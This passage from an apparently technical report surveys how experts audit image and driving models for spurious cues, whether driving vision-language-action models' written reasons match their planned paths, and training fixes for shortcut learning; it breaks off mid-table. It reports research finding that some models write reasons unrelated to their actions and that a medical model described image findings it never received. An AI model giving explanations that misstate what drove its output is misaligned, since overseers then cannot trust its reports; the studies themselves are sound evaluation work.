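### Automation bias and confirmation bias

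Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads people to overlook what the machine missed and to accept its errors. Explanations can make this worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and didn't assess its content. When the model was wrong, they did best with the types of explanation they liked and trusted least.

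Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Experts were more likely to adopt the AI's estimate if it was close to their earlier wrong estimate. Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study of ear infections in which doctors almost never revised a wrong decision that an AI had confirmed. Such cases made up two-thirds of the errors in that study.

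People can also use an explanation to confirm what they already believe. In another study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, participants deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 used an AI's explanations to justify their first decision, but didn't change their minds when the explanations contradicted it. Similarly, a dermatologist who expects a good model to rely on a mole's border could approve a model too quickly because its heatmap highlights the border.

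Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI in general, but weakened their tendency to favour estimates that matched their own. Giving reviewers more time may therefore reduce automation bias without reducing confirmation bias.

### Blinding, planted shortcuts and independent reviewers

Blinding works against both biases because it withholds the information that triggers them. The dermatologists in the 2023 melanoma audit didn't know the classifier's answer, so they could neither defer to it nor look for agreement with their own. If a review requires showing the model's answer, experts can at least write down their own judgement first. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first, with a written explanation, raised by 19 percentage points the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy,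 so this safeguard is probably weaker than blinding.

Planted shortcuts let a team measure how often its reviewers go wrong, although they don't remove a bias. The team mixes models with known faults among sound ones, then counts the faults the reviewers catch and the sound models they reject. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a suitable collection of 130 object-recognition models with 18 types of planted dependence, on features such as an object's colour or its background. For example, one model that detects suits responds more strongly when a woman is wearing the suit. The researchers built the collection to test software, but a team could also show such models to people. The team could adjust the strength of each dependence to find out how strong a fault has to be before its reviewers notice it.

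When a model's fault is already known, researchers also don't have to argue about who is right. Such disagreements can change a study's results. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI. Measured against the public dataset's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI. But a panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who didn't know those labels, considered 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, measured against the panel's diagnoses, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The findings on whether the students relied too much on the AI also depended on how the researchers treated the indeterminate images.

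Experts disagree about explanations as well as diagnoses. When three dermatologists rated the explanations in Xu and colleagues' study, their agreement was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One expert's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence, and it helps to ask several. If each of k reviewers independently notices a bad reason with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

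1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

With p = 0.4, three reviewers together catch 78% of bad reasons. The same formula applies to false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good reasons, 27% of good reasons will draw at least one objection. A single objection should therefore lead to an experiment rather than immediate rejection. Roelofs and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off when they counted a road user as causal if any one of five labellers had marked it.

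Reviewers with the same training often miss the same things, so the benefit is smaller than the formula predicts. Discussion can reduce the benefit further. Rosbach and colleagues note that consulting a group of peers generally reduces bias, but that a colleague who agrees with a wrong diagnosis can strengthen it. Reviewers should record their findings separately before they talk, and at least one should come from another discipline.

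### Signals that experts cannot see

Doctors also reject correct advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. Dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 10% of cases, while those who were initially right kept their answer in 86% of cases where the AI was wrong. In contrast, participants in a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations.

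Some models use signals that no expert can see, unlike the lesion features that were visible to the dermatologists. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that recognised a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no difference that would make this possible. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later tested 26 ophthalmologists on the task in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. The ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without their training.

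Networks can also recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author) trained networks on chest X-rays from three American collections. Tested on the collections they had not been trained on, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers stress that race is a social category and not a biological one. They worried that a diagnostic model might misclassify Black patients because of their race without any radiologist being able to tell from the images.

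The same team took a network trained to detect disease, froze it and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The diagnostic network therefore contained information about race, although this result doesn't show whether its diagnoses depended on that information.

### What is an expert's veto worth?

A team could let its experts veto any model whose reasons they don't recognise as evidence. One reason to do so is that many of the strange cues found in medical models, from hospital tokens to surgical ink, turned out to be traces of confounders. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that machine learning readily finds patterns that hold in one sample of patients but not in the wider population. A cue that contradicts medical knowledge is therefore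 more likely to be an accident of the data than a discovery.

That record may be somewhat one-sided, because researchers who look for confounders mostly report confounders. If experts had rejected a real sign before anyone tested it, nobody would know. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that established dogma can keep experts from even proposing new signs of disease. Medical reasoning about causes has also been wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects examples, including drugs for irregular heartbeats that increased deaths after heart attacks. Surgeons also long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, based on a theory that clinical trials later disproved.

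A veto is most useful when the expert can see the cue and knows how it got into the image. A radiologist who objects to a model relying on a chest drain knows that a doctor inserted the drain after the diagnosis, so her objection holds however accurate the model is on treated patients. Her objection is weaker if she can only say that she has never heard of the sign. It then makes sense to treat the veto as a demand for evidence, and to keep the model out of use until that evidence is available. If the sign is real, the delay does some harm, but that harm is usually easier to reverse than the harm from a confounder.

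Experts can't reject a cue they can't see. For race, an auditor can still use patients' recorded race to compare the model's error rates between groups, without knowing which cues the model uses. Banerjee and colleagues point out that public regulatory documents didn't report results for these groups.

### Telling a new sign from a confounder

Testing at independent sites is the simplest check, and the retinal result held up, though performance fell. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the AUC of 0.97. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, obtained an AUC of 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a varied group of patients. Another model, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, was 86.5%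 accurate on photographs from its training collection and 78.6% accurate at an outside hospital. Disease explains much of that drop, since the model's accuracy at the outside hospital was 85.4% for healthy eyes but only 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of sharp vision.

The race result held up better across sites, but sites in one country can share a confounder. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested possible explanations one at a time. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases with at most 0.61. Altering the images didn't isolate the signal either. Dimming the bones left an AUC of at least 0.94 for Black patients. Blanking out any one of nine squares hardly changed performance, and most squares were informative on their own. Networks could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists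 couldn't tell they were X-rays.

These tests make it unlikely that any one of the suspected factors explains the result, but the researchers acknowledge that a combination still could. The apparent position of the collarbones may also contribute, since Lang and colleagues found that it influenced another classifier of race. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody can say how much of the signal comes from patients' bodies and how much from the way hospitals take the images.

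For the retina, researchers have found part of a mechanism. Delavari and colleagues used explanations of a network only to generate hypotheses, then measured the proposed features directly. According to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, an abstract of their work, retests on a new dataset confirmed five of the nine hypotheses. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more nodes and branches, a larger area covered by vessels in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker region around the optic disc. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises work by another group, which predicted young adults' sex from measured features such as the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the area around it. Their AUC was 0.78, well below the networks' 0.97, so the networks probably use other features too.

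A real difference between men and women is not necessarily evidence of disease. If a model for an eye disease used these features, an expert would still have to ask whether the disease is more common in one sex or whether the training data merely contained more sick men. But she could now check the features herself. After Delavari and colleagues taught the 26 ophthalmologists what to look for, they became significantly better at telling male from female retinas.

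## Can a system's own explanation of its decision be trusted?

An expert who studies a heatmap has to work out which feature in the bright area mattered. Some newer systems write their reasons in sentences. A driving VLA may write that it is slowing down for a cyclist before it outputs a path for the car, and a driving-safety specialist can judge that sentence without knowing about neural networks. But a neural network also produces the sentence, and like any other explanation, it could sound right without matching what produced the path.

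### The developers' case

The chip maker NVIDIA offers a family of driving VLAs called Alpamayo, which it presents to developers as a step beyond "black-box" path planning. In *LLM Info*, an August 2026 description of the family, NVIDIA says that written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". It also expects safety engineers to use these reasons to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or path generation.

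*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first of these models, describes how the model learned to write its reasons. Some of the driving explanations in existing collections were too vague to imply any action, such as advice to be cautious. Others cited things irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. Some relied on hindsight, because the annotators had watched the whole video and cited events the driver could not yet have seen.

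NVIDIA's remedy is a type of label it calls a chain of causation. An annotator first watches two seconds of video that end just before a driver changes speed or direction, and marks whatever might influence the driver. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list and writes a sentence linking it to causes already marked. The rules give priority to the nearest cause, so a driver further back in a queue at a red light is recorded as stopping for the car ahead rather than for the light. The dataset contains 700,000 labelled clips. People check only a small part of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 write the rest from the video and the recorded path.

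A model that had learned to imitate these labels could still cite causes that weren't in the scene, or write one manoeuvre and plan another. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, another AI model grades from 0 to 5 how well the written reason matches the label. For the second, a simple program gives 1 if the manoeuvre in the written reason matches the planned path's steering and acceleration, and 0 otherwise. The third rewards a smooth path that avoids collisions and stays close to the human driver's. This training raised the graded quality of the reasons by 45% and their consistency with the path by 37%.

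The model that wrote reasons also drove better. In difficult scenes, the best of its six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the real one, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In simulation, the model that wrote reasons left the road 35% less often and came too close to other road users 25% less often.

None of these figures shows that the cause the model wrote down led it to choose the path. The labels record what an annotator believed had influenced a human driver, and the grading model compares the written cause with those labels. The consistency reward checks only the manoeuvre. A model that writes "slow down for the cyclist" but slows down because of a crosswalk can earn all three rewards.

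### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call written reasoning functional if it improves a model's decisions and faithful if it reflects how the model reached them. The comparison between Alpamayo-R1 and the model trained on paths alone is evidence that Alpamayo-R1's reasoning is functional, but that reasoning need not be faithful. For instance, learning to name causes may teach a network to notice cyclists, which would improve its paths even if they never depend on the written reasoning.

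The structure of these models allows this. If o stands for the camera images and the car's recent motion, z for the written reasoning and a for the path, the model first writes z and then chooses a:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o).

The last term contains both o and z, so the path can depend directly on the images as well as on the text. Foutter and colleagues define a strictly faithful model as one in which the images can influence the path only through the text. In such a model, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would make the car turn right, whatever the cameras showed.

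A practical driving model probably couldn't meet this standard, since a short sentence doesn't give the exact position of the kerb. A reviewer can also manage with less, because she mainly needs to know whether the path would have been different without the cyclist mentioned in the sentence. The cyclist may have changed the path even if the sentence had no effect on it, just as a passenger can correctly explain why the driver braked. Testing a written reason therefore takes two experiments, one that changes the text and one that changes the object it names.

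Foutter and colleagues first ran a simpler check of whether an Alpamayo model's paths depend on its reasoning. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. If the paths depended on the reasoning, better paths should mostly come with better reasons. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave different reasons and whether each reason fitted the scene. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later version had the better reason, but it also improved in scenes where neither reason fitted, and in some where the earlier version's reason was better. The researchers acknowledge that this result is inconclusive. Settling the question would require an intervention.

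### Changing the text

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, an October 2026 study from the Korean university KAIST, reports both experiments on four driving VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, a version of Alpamayo-R1 without reinforcement learning, and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5.

For the text experiment, the researchers let a model write its reason, edited the reason and had the model continue from the edited version with the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

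- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They swapped in a decision from another scene.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- They negated the decision with a fixed template, so that a reason to stop for a pedestrian became a statement that the way was clear.

A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also had the model continue from a paraphrase of its own reason. If a<sub>0</sub> is the path after the original text, a<sub>T</sub> the path after an edit and a<sub>P</sub> the path after the paraphrase, the effect of the edit is

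Δ<sub>T</sub> = D(a<sub>T</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>) − D(a<sub>P</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>),

where D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. The paraphrase does the same job here as the control edit in an image experiment.

To put the effects on a common scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives each text effect as a percentage of that shift. The scenes come from DriveLM, a public dataset, and PhysicalAI-AV, a set of recordings published by NVIDIA.

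| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Shift from blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

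AutoVLA and ORION needed some text of the usual kind but were much less sensitive to its content. By contrast, all three changes of content moved Alpamayo-1.5's path, but deleting the reason moved the path no more than rewording the reason did. Apparently the model can plan much the same path from the images alone, but a wrong reason changes that path.

The KAIST researchers stress that even the largest effect of a change in content was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a severe standard, because blanking removes everything the car can see. For Alpamayo-1.5, a rewritten decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, and by about 2.1 metres at its end. If the edit replaced a small nudge to the left with one to the right, 0.64 metres could be most of the change expected from a model that followed the edit fully, but if it replaced stopping with driving on, 0.64 metres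 would be very little. The percentages are useful for comparing edits within one model, but they don't show how closely the path followed the edited sentence.

Reinforcement learning may tie the path more closely to the text, but the difference between the two Alpamayo models can't establish this on its own, because NVIDIA also gave Alpamayo-1.5 a newer underlying language model.

### Removing the object

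In the image experiment, the researchers erased the object that a model had named as the cause of its manoeuvre, then ran the model again from the start so that it wrote a new reason and planned a new path. People corrected the objects' outlines before removal and discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

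The new reasons never cited the erased object, so the explanations depended on what the cameras showed and weren't just stock phrases. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The truck was therefore probably not a reason for the original path, even though the explanation cited it. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occurred.

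### How a path can match a reason it ignores

The KAIST researchers also compared the models' unedited reasons with their paths. For every scene in which the text specified left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance.

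The two models' results seem contradictory. AutoVLA's path matched its text but hardly changed when the text's content did, while Alpamayo-1.5's path changed with the content despite not matching it.

AutoVLA's text and path probably agree because both depend on the same inputs, which are camera images and a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and plan a path to the left without the words influencing the path. Replacing the words with "turn right" then changes the path little, because the instruction is unchanged. A reviewer who saw only the unedited outputs would find that the text and path agree, and might wrongly conclude that the model acts on what it writes.

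For Alpamayo-1.5, part of the answer is that the two tests measure different things. The text experiment measured how far the path moved in any direction. A model that brakes when its text contains "stop" will show a large effect even if its path never follows "left" or "right".

The side on which a path ends is also a poor test of the manoeuvres that Alpamayo models often describe. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary offset, after which the car returns to its place in the lane or its original lane. A car that nudges left around a parked van, as its text says, may be back in the middle of the lane when the path ends about six seconds later. If the road bends right, the path will end on the right. AutoVLA's paths after "left" and "right" on DriveLM ended 7.06 metres apart at the median, which suggests turns or lane changes, for which the end point is a fair test. For Alpamayo-1.5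 the gap was 0.01 metres. The 46% rate may therefore understate how often its path followed its text. Measuring the largest sideways movement relative to the lane would be a fairer test.

But some of the mismatch between explanation and action is real. When Foutter and colleagues inserted a cyclist into a road scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

### Knowing which objects matter

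A model's written reason is useful to a reviewer only if the model can distinguish causes from things that are merely present. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with questions about real street scenes, and divides everything visible in a scene into three groups.

An entity is active if the car would be behaving differently now had the entity been absent for the past two seconds. In symbols, X is active when

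S(G) ≠ S(G<sup>−X</sup>),

where G is the scene, G<sup>−X</sup> is the scene without X, and S gives the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. An entity is dormant if it has no influence now but could acquire one within half a second through a single realistic change. All other entities are distractors. At a junction, the green light that lets the car proceed is active, a pedestrian waiting beside the crosswalk is dormant, and a car parked on the shoulder is a distractor.

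The dormant group fills a gap in tests that delete road users, such as the one by Roelofs and colleagues. Deleting the waiting pedestrian shouldn't change the path, so such a test can't show whether the model is tracking her. A tester has to move her into the road to find out.

Sorting entities this way was hard for AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 drew a graph of causes for each scene, and people reviewed all 3,189 graphs and corrected 46% of them. Nine in ten corrections changed an entity's group, most often because the model had listed a distractor as a cause. The instructions given to the model may have caused some of these errors. Still, they are a reason for caution when training a driving model on causes that another model has labelled.

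The researchers used the corrected graphs to derive 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. A check of 365 questions found errors in 0.82%. The researchers tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models that take in images and text. Cosmos-Reason-2, one of the general-purpose models, scored highest at 70.6%, and the best driving VLA scored 69.3%. Four driving VLAs scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing. The order is similar on NVIDIA's own reasoning benchmark, where the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super, the newest Alpamayo model, scored 0.433.

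Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, about 34 points below its underlying language model, Cosmos-Reason-2. Chembu and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to the rewards used in training for driving. But they counted every answer they couldn't parse as wrong, so a score below chance may partly be due to the model no longer reliably answering yes or no.

The models that answered the questions best were not the ones that drove best. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the predicted path was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether any one model's text influences its path. But it does rule out using good driving as a substitute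 for checking a model's grasp of causes.

The benchmark also includes 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, for example with the green light turned red. When a question described such a change in words, most models either kept close to their original path or overreacted. The reference paths are computer-generated, since nobody can record what a driver would have done. Another path might have been just as good.

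Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with contradictory instructions in a single scene, and Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change. This is compatible with the KAIST result, which is an average effect over 349 driving events and could include many with no effect.

### Training for consistency

If reasons and paths disagree, developers can try to train the disagreement away. Foutter and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published an attempt in July 2026. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it outputs a path. A second model, named Pinocchio, checks five pairs for consistency:

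- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path.

An output counts as consistent only if all five checks succeed:

F = R<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>2</sub> × R<sub>3</sub> × R<sub>4</sub> × R<sub>5</sub>,

where each R is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 otherwise. Pinocchio learned from labels by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. On new examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 87%.

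The researchers then trained four versions of the planner, among others, using only scenes from the United States, and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Consistent outputs | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasons that match an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward for accurate paths and from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

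Pinocchio's reward raised consistency by 18 percentage points over a reward for accurate paths alone, and by 4 points over a reward similar to the one NVIDIA used for written reasons. It also increased path error by about 4%. Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini scores highly. The planner trained with Pinocchio matched its path to its text best, but the version trained to match an expert's reasons described the images more accurately.

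Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations, so they used Gemini to insert hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both its text and its path, and for a matching reason, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. This is a difference of only two scenes, five instead of three, though they report it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The difference was larger for paths alone, where the Pinocchio-trained planner responded suitably in 31.8% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 15.4%. However, the Pinocchio-trained planner's text gave a suitable response in only 18.2% of scenes. In at least nine scenes, then, its path responded suitably when its text did not, so something other than the written reason must have produced the response.

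Consistency is necessary for strict faithfulness. If the path depends on the images only through the text, and each step follows from the one before, all five checks must succeed. But passing the checks doesn't prove strict faithfulness, because a model can compute its path directly from the images and write a text that fits. AutoVLA seems to do this. Its text and path agreed in 93% of scenes, although the content of the text had little influence on the path.

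Training for consistency doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a model can earn the reward either by making its path follow its text or by making its text describe the path it would have planned anyway. Only an experiment that edits the text can distinguish the two.

### Written reasons in medicine

Medical models that take in images and text also explain their answers, usually to exam questions that combine an image with a patient's history. Even a correct answer with a sensible account of the image can be weak evidence that the model read the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in September in *MedQA-MM*, which tested 13 configurations of openly available models on six collections of such questions.

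| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.63% |
| Question and answer options | 53.96% |
| Image and answer options | 43.84% |
| Answer options only | 29.71% |

Removing the image lowered accuracy by less than nine points. The models could often infer the answer from the patient's history, which may be good medicine but doesn't involve reading the image. They also used clues unrelated to medicine. When the right option was noticeably longer than the others, editing the options to remove that clue lowered accuracy by 6.58 points.

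Wang and colleagues then filtered and repaired questions to make a set of 1,000 that are harder to answer without the image. Accuracy without the image fell to 5.21%, which is worse than guessing, so the selection must have favoured questions that models get wrong from text alone. Even with the image, accuracy was only 26.59%.

In another experiment, researchers erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images and compared the models' answers and explanations before and after. Some models' scores fell by more than three points. Others often mentioned the marks but answered almost as well without them, so an explanation that cites an arrow doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

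*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, found that a model's explanation of its answer can include invented observations. The researchers selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. With the image removed, GPT-5, then a leading model, answered 37.7% of them correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When asked to explain an answer, it could describe findings in an image it had never received.

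The team also reviewed explanations by hand. Some correct answers relied on features that weren't in the image. Sometimes the model misread the image at the start, and each further step made the error more convincing. Other explanations went through the image region by region without getting any closer to the answer. These audits identify kinds of failure but don't measure how common they are. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but Wang and colleagues' 2026 results show that the exams still have the underlying problem of right answers that don't need the image.

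### Using a written reason in a review

A written reason is a good source of hypotheses because it names a specific object that a perception expert can remove, and a driving-safety specialist can read it in seconds. The KAIST researchers used the models' texts to choose what to erase. Together, the two experiments lead to one of four conclusions about a scene.

| Path changes without the named object | Path changes when the text's meaning changes | Conclusion |
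|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The object is a reason, and the text also influences the path. |
| Yes | No | The object is a reason. The text describes it correctly but has no influence of its own. |
| No | Yes | The text influences the path, but the object it names does not. |
| No | No | The text is no guide to the path in this scene. |

Either of the first two results is good enough for most reviews. The third is dangerous because the text sounds right and has real influence, yet the car would do the same thing on an empty road. A "no" in either column is weaker evidence than a "yes" because a second cause can hide the effect of the first.

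Written reasons also expose some faults without an experiment. Something has gone wrong if the written reason is that the car will yield but its planned path accelerates, or if the reason refers to a pedestrian who isn't there. A checker like Pinocchio could search thousands of recordings for such contradictions and pass them to a specialist. A team can also collect the scenes in which a model wrote that it was slowing for a pedestrian, then erase the crosswalk from a sample of them to see whether the decision changes.

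A reviewer can't expect a model's explanation to reveal that its decision depended on something a driver would consider irrelevant. NVIDIA's annotators write down only causes that would make sense to a driver, and the reward for good reasoning favours sentences like theirs. A model trained this way has no examples such as "slowing down because of the paint on the road". If its decision does depend on the paint, its explanation will most likely mention a pedestrian instead.

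## What can be done when a model is right for the wrong reasons?

Once a team has confirmed that a model depends on a cue it should ignore, the team can change the training data, give some training images more weight, or penalise the model for using the cue. The simplest repairs only require the domain expert to name the cue, while others require her to mark images or correct the model's explanations.

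### Breaking the link in the data

In the invented road data, most frames with a pedestrian show a crosswalk and most frames without one don't. The team can collect more frames of people away from crosswalks and of empty crosswalks until the crosswalk no longer predicts the label. Or it can toss a coin for each training frame and paint in or erase a crosswalk depending on the result. The crosswalk detector would then be right on about half of the training frames instead of 90%, so training would no longer favour it.

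Even a few training images that break the spurious correlation help. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a network handled worst. This worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when every training image showed a bird on its matching background, 73.8% when 5% of the images were exceptions, and 91.9% when half were.

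Randomising the misleading feature in existing images can achieve a similar effect without new photographs. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, put a grey square in pictures of clothing. The square's shade corresponded to the type of garment in the training images but was random in the test images, and a network scored 48% on the test. Adding one copy of each training image with a randomly shaded square raised this to 82%. Three copies raised it to 85%, and five brought no further gain.

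Editing images to randomise a cue works only if software can change the cue cleanly, which rules out a hospital signature spread across a whole X-ray. It also prevents the model from using the cue for any purpose, so a driving-safety specialist should object to randomising crosswalks if the model must also predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

### Giving rare cases more weight

If the training data already contain some exceptions, the team can make them count for more. It then needs to know, for each image, whether the cue is present. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst-off group,

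max<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>,

where L<sub>g</sub> is the average loss in group g. Both invented detectors are wrong in 10% of all frames. But the crosswalk detector is wrong in every frame of its worst group, compared with 10% for the shape detector, so the new objective favours the shape detector.

This objective can stop working when a large network memorises the training images, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group and there is nothing left to correct. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 training images. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore combined group DRO with either a stronger penalty on large parameters or early stopping. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

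Kirichenko and colleagues found a repair that needs less training. Their network with 38.4% worst-group accuracy scored 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey, so it had learned to recognise birds but gave the background too much weight. They retrained only the last layer, which weighs the features, on a small set with equal numbers of images for each combination of bird and background. This repair is possible because the network contains information it doesn't use, although the same kind of information can mislead an auditor when a linear probe finds it.

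Retraining only the last layer can fail because the features it needs may be missing. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can discard important features before the last layer, and they improved results by drawing on all layers. In an experiment in *Peel, Don't Whack*, a network was trained from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs with four artificial shortcuts available. Retraining its last layer on edited images raised worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

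That experiment also shows a limit of reweighting. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, so the expected number of images in which all four disagreed with it was 8,000 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> = 0.05. Reweighting can't help a group that has no images, but editing can create images for that group.

### Penalising a marked region

An expert can also mark where the model should not look. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built such marks into the loss:

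L = −Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>nk</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> (A<sub>nd</sub> ∂/∂x<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>².

The first term is the usual error. For image n, y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model gives class k. In the second term, A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if the expert marked input d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This term grows when a small change to a marked input would change the model's log probabilities. The third term discourages large parameters θ<sub>i</sub>, and λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the weights of the two penalties.

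A small example is a model with two inputs, "body" and "crosswalk", both equal to 1 in a frame that shows a pedestrian. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the weights add up to 2.2, the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.90. The expert marks the crosswalk as irrelevant. For this kind of model, the derivative in the second term is the crosswalk's weight times −0.8 (1 − 2 × 0.90). The table compares two such models, with λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.01.

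| | Relies on crosswalk | Relies on body |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for body and crosswalk | 0.2 and 2.0 | 2.0 and 0.2 |
| Usual error, −log 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
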